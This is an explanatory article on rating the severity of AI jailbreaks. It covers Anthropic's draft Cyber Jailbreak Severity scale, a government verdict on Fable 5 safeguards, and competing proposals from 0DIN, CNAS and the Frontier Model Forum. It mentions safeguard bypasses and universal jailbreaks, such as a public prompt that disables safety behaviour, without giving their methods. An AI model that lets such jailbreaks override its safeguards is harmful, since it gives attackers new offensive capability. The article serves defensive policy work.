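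The verdict is surprising because it also covers the old safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 because of a bypass of those safeguards. If CAISI found the old version extraordinarily strong, its verdict is no evidence that the new classifier was needed. The researchers may have meant that the safeguards were very strong overall despite having one gap, but a single phrase isn't enough to tell.

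The verdict also changed as other people repeated it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) mentions only the new safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic never claimed that it had.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, speaking directly for the government, said in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This confirms that the government was satisfied, but not why.

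### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity on June 30 and published a fuller draft in early July. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity. It has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

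Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused, gets the top score of 4. Output that an expert has to sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
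- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and other known jailbreaks that would make this one worse. However, if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

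*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions two of the examples that Anthropic published. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

#### Two invented cases

In case A, a prompt spreads on social media and gets a model to carry out many kinds of textbook attack, all of which free tools can already carry out. In case B, a research team works for months on a technique that finds one unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use, and reports it privately.

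| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | High | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, works on the first try | Low, needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Full marks | 0 |
| Outcome | CJS-0 | Provisional level from little more than 4 points, which reviewers may raise |

Case A could easily have the higher total if the reviewers only added up the scores. The rule about zero capability gain prevents this, which is sensible because nobody can do anything new with the prompt. Case B gets few points because it is narrow, hard to use and secret, although the flaw could do enormous damage. Anthropic allows for this by listing a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

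Both outcomes therefore depend more on someone's judgement than on arithmetic. Reviewers can only raise a provisional level, which protects against a company that wants to play down a finding, but the company could still do so by scoring capability gain as 0. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored 0 on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models and been rated CJS-0.

### Should a rating fall when other models improve?

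Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. It illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that date would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

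The argument for this approach is that a jailbreak does harm only by letting people do something they couldn't otherwise do. A fixed standard would also go out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that an ability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice later. If the rating never fell, developers would have to keep blocking work that defenders routinely do with other tools.

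But Log4Shell is an easy case. The tools that can now find it also help defenders remove it, so the danger has fallen along with the rating. Suppose five companies release models that can all find a new type of flaw, and most software still contains it. A jailbreak of a sixth model would score 0 for capability gain, although attackers are more dangerous than before. That score would be correct, since the sixth jailbreak adds little, but a government official could easily take it to mean that there is little to worry about.

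Small speedups can also add up. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, makes expert attackers 10% faster than the best tool available before it. No single jailbreak would look serious, but after ten such models, attackers would be working about 2.6 times as fast as at the start. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The report also notes that a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

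A moving baseline also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' products. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each. It is unclear whether a model that has to be jailbroken first counts as an available tool. If it does, one developer's careless release could change the rating of a jailbreak of another developer's product from serious to minor, even though nobody had fixed it.

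An alternative scale from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, treats jailbreaks that affect many companies as more serious. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10, and a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested developers whose models the technique works on. A technique that works on models from all five tested developers therefore scores at least 2 points more than an otherwise identical one that works on only one developer's. This scale suits someone deciding how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's measure is better for deciding whether one product has become more dangerous than the tools around it.

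Developers could reduce the confusion by publishing two severity ratings, one relative to today's tools and one relative to a baseline fixed on a stated date. If the first fell while the second stayed high, readers would know that other tools now offered similar help and that the jailbreak was still dangerous. Developers would also need to name the tools they used for comparison so that others could repeat the test.

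### Criticism and later proposals

Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the industry a common way to describe severity, but many organisations also used it to decide what to fix first, and it worked badly for that. Its basic score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected computer is exposed. The article cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS.

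The article describes a similar gap in Anthropic's draft, which doesn't account for what the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust for this themselves. The article predicts that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

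CNAS's proposal covers part of this gap. It has four measures, three of them similar to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long autonomous task. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 would rate higher on depth after it was extended to long tasks.

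The two proposals differ most on who does the rating. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can score jailbreaks of its own product. Resilient Cyber argues that this will raise the same doubts as software companies rating their own flaws, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The article's author is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. Testing across the industry would be especially useful because the capability score depends on what other companies' models can do, and a developer has an interest in finding that they can do a lot.

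CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the severity. The responses, from mildest to harshest, would be patching the jailbreak, making broader repairs to the safeguards, limiting access to users with verified identities, and shutting the model down. In June, the government's order led straight to a shutdown. If officials had first tested the report's tasks on other models, as Anthropic did later, they might have settled for a patch. But government reviewers would have their own interests too, and a department that had already restricted a model might be slow to rate the jailbreak as minor.

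Anthropic has called its scale an early draft and invited criticism. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's measures. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as similar to CVSS. The forum includes more developers than Anthropic alone, but its members would still be rating jailbreaks of their own products.

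None of these proposals requires the US government to use the same scale, and the White House has kept its own testing framework secret. So a developer that rates a jailbreak as minor can't predict whether officials will agree.
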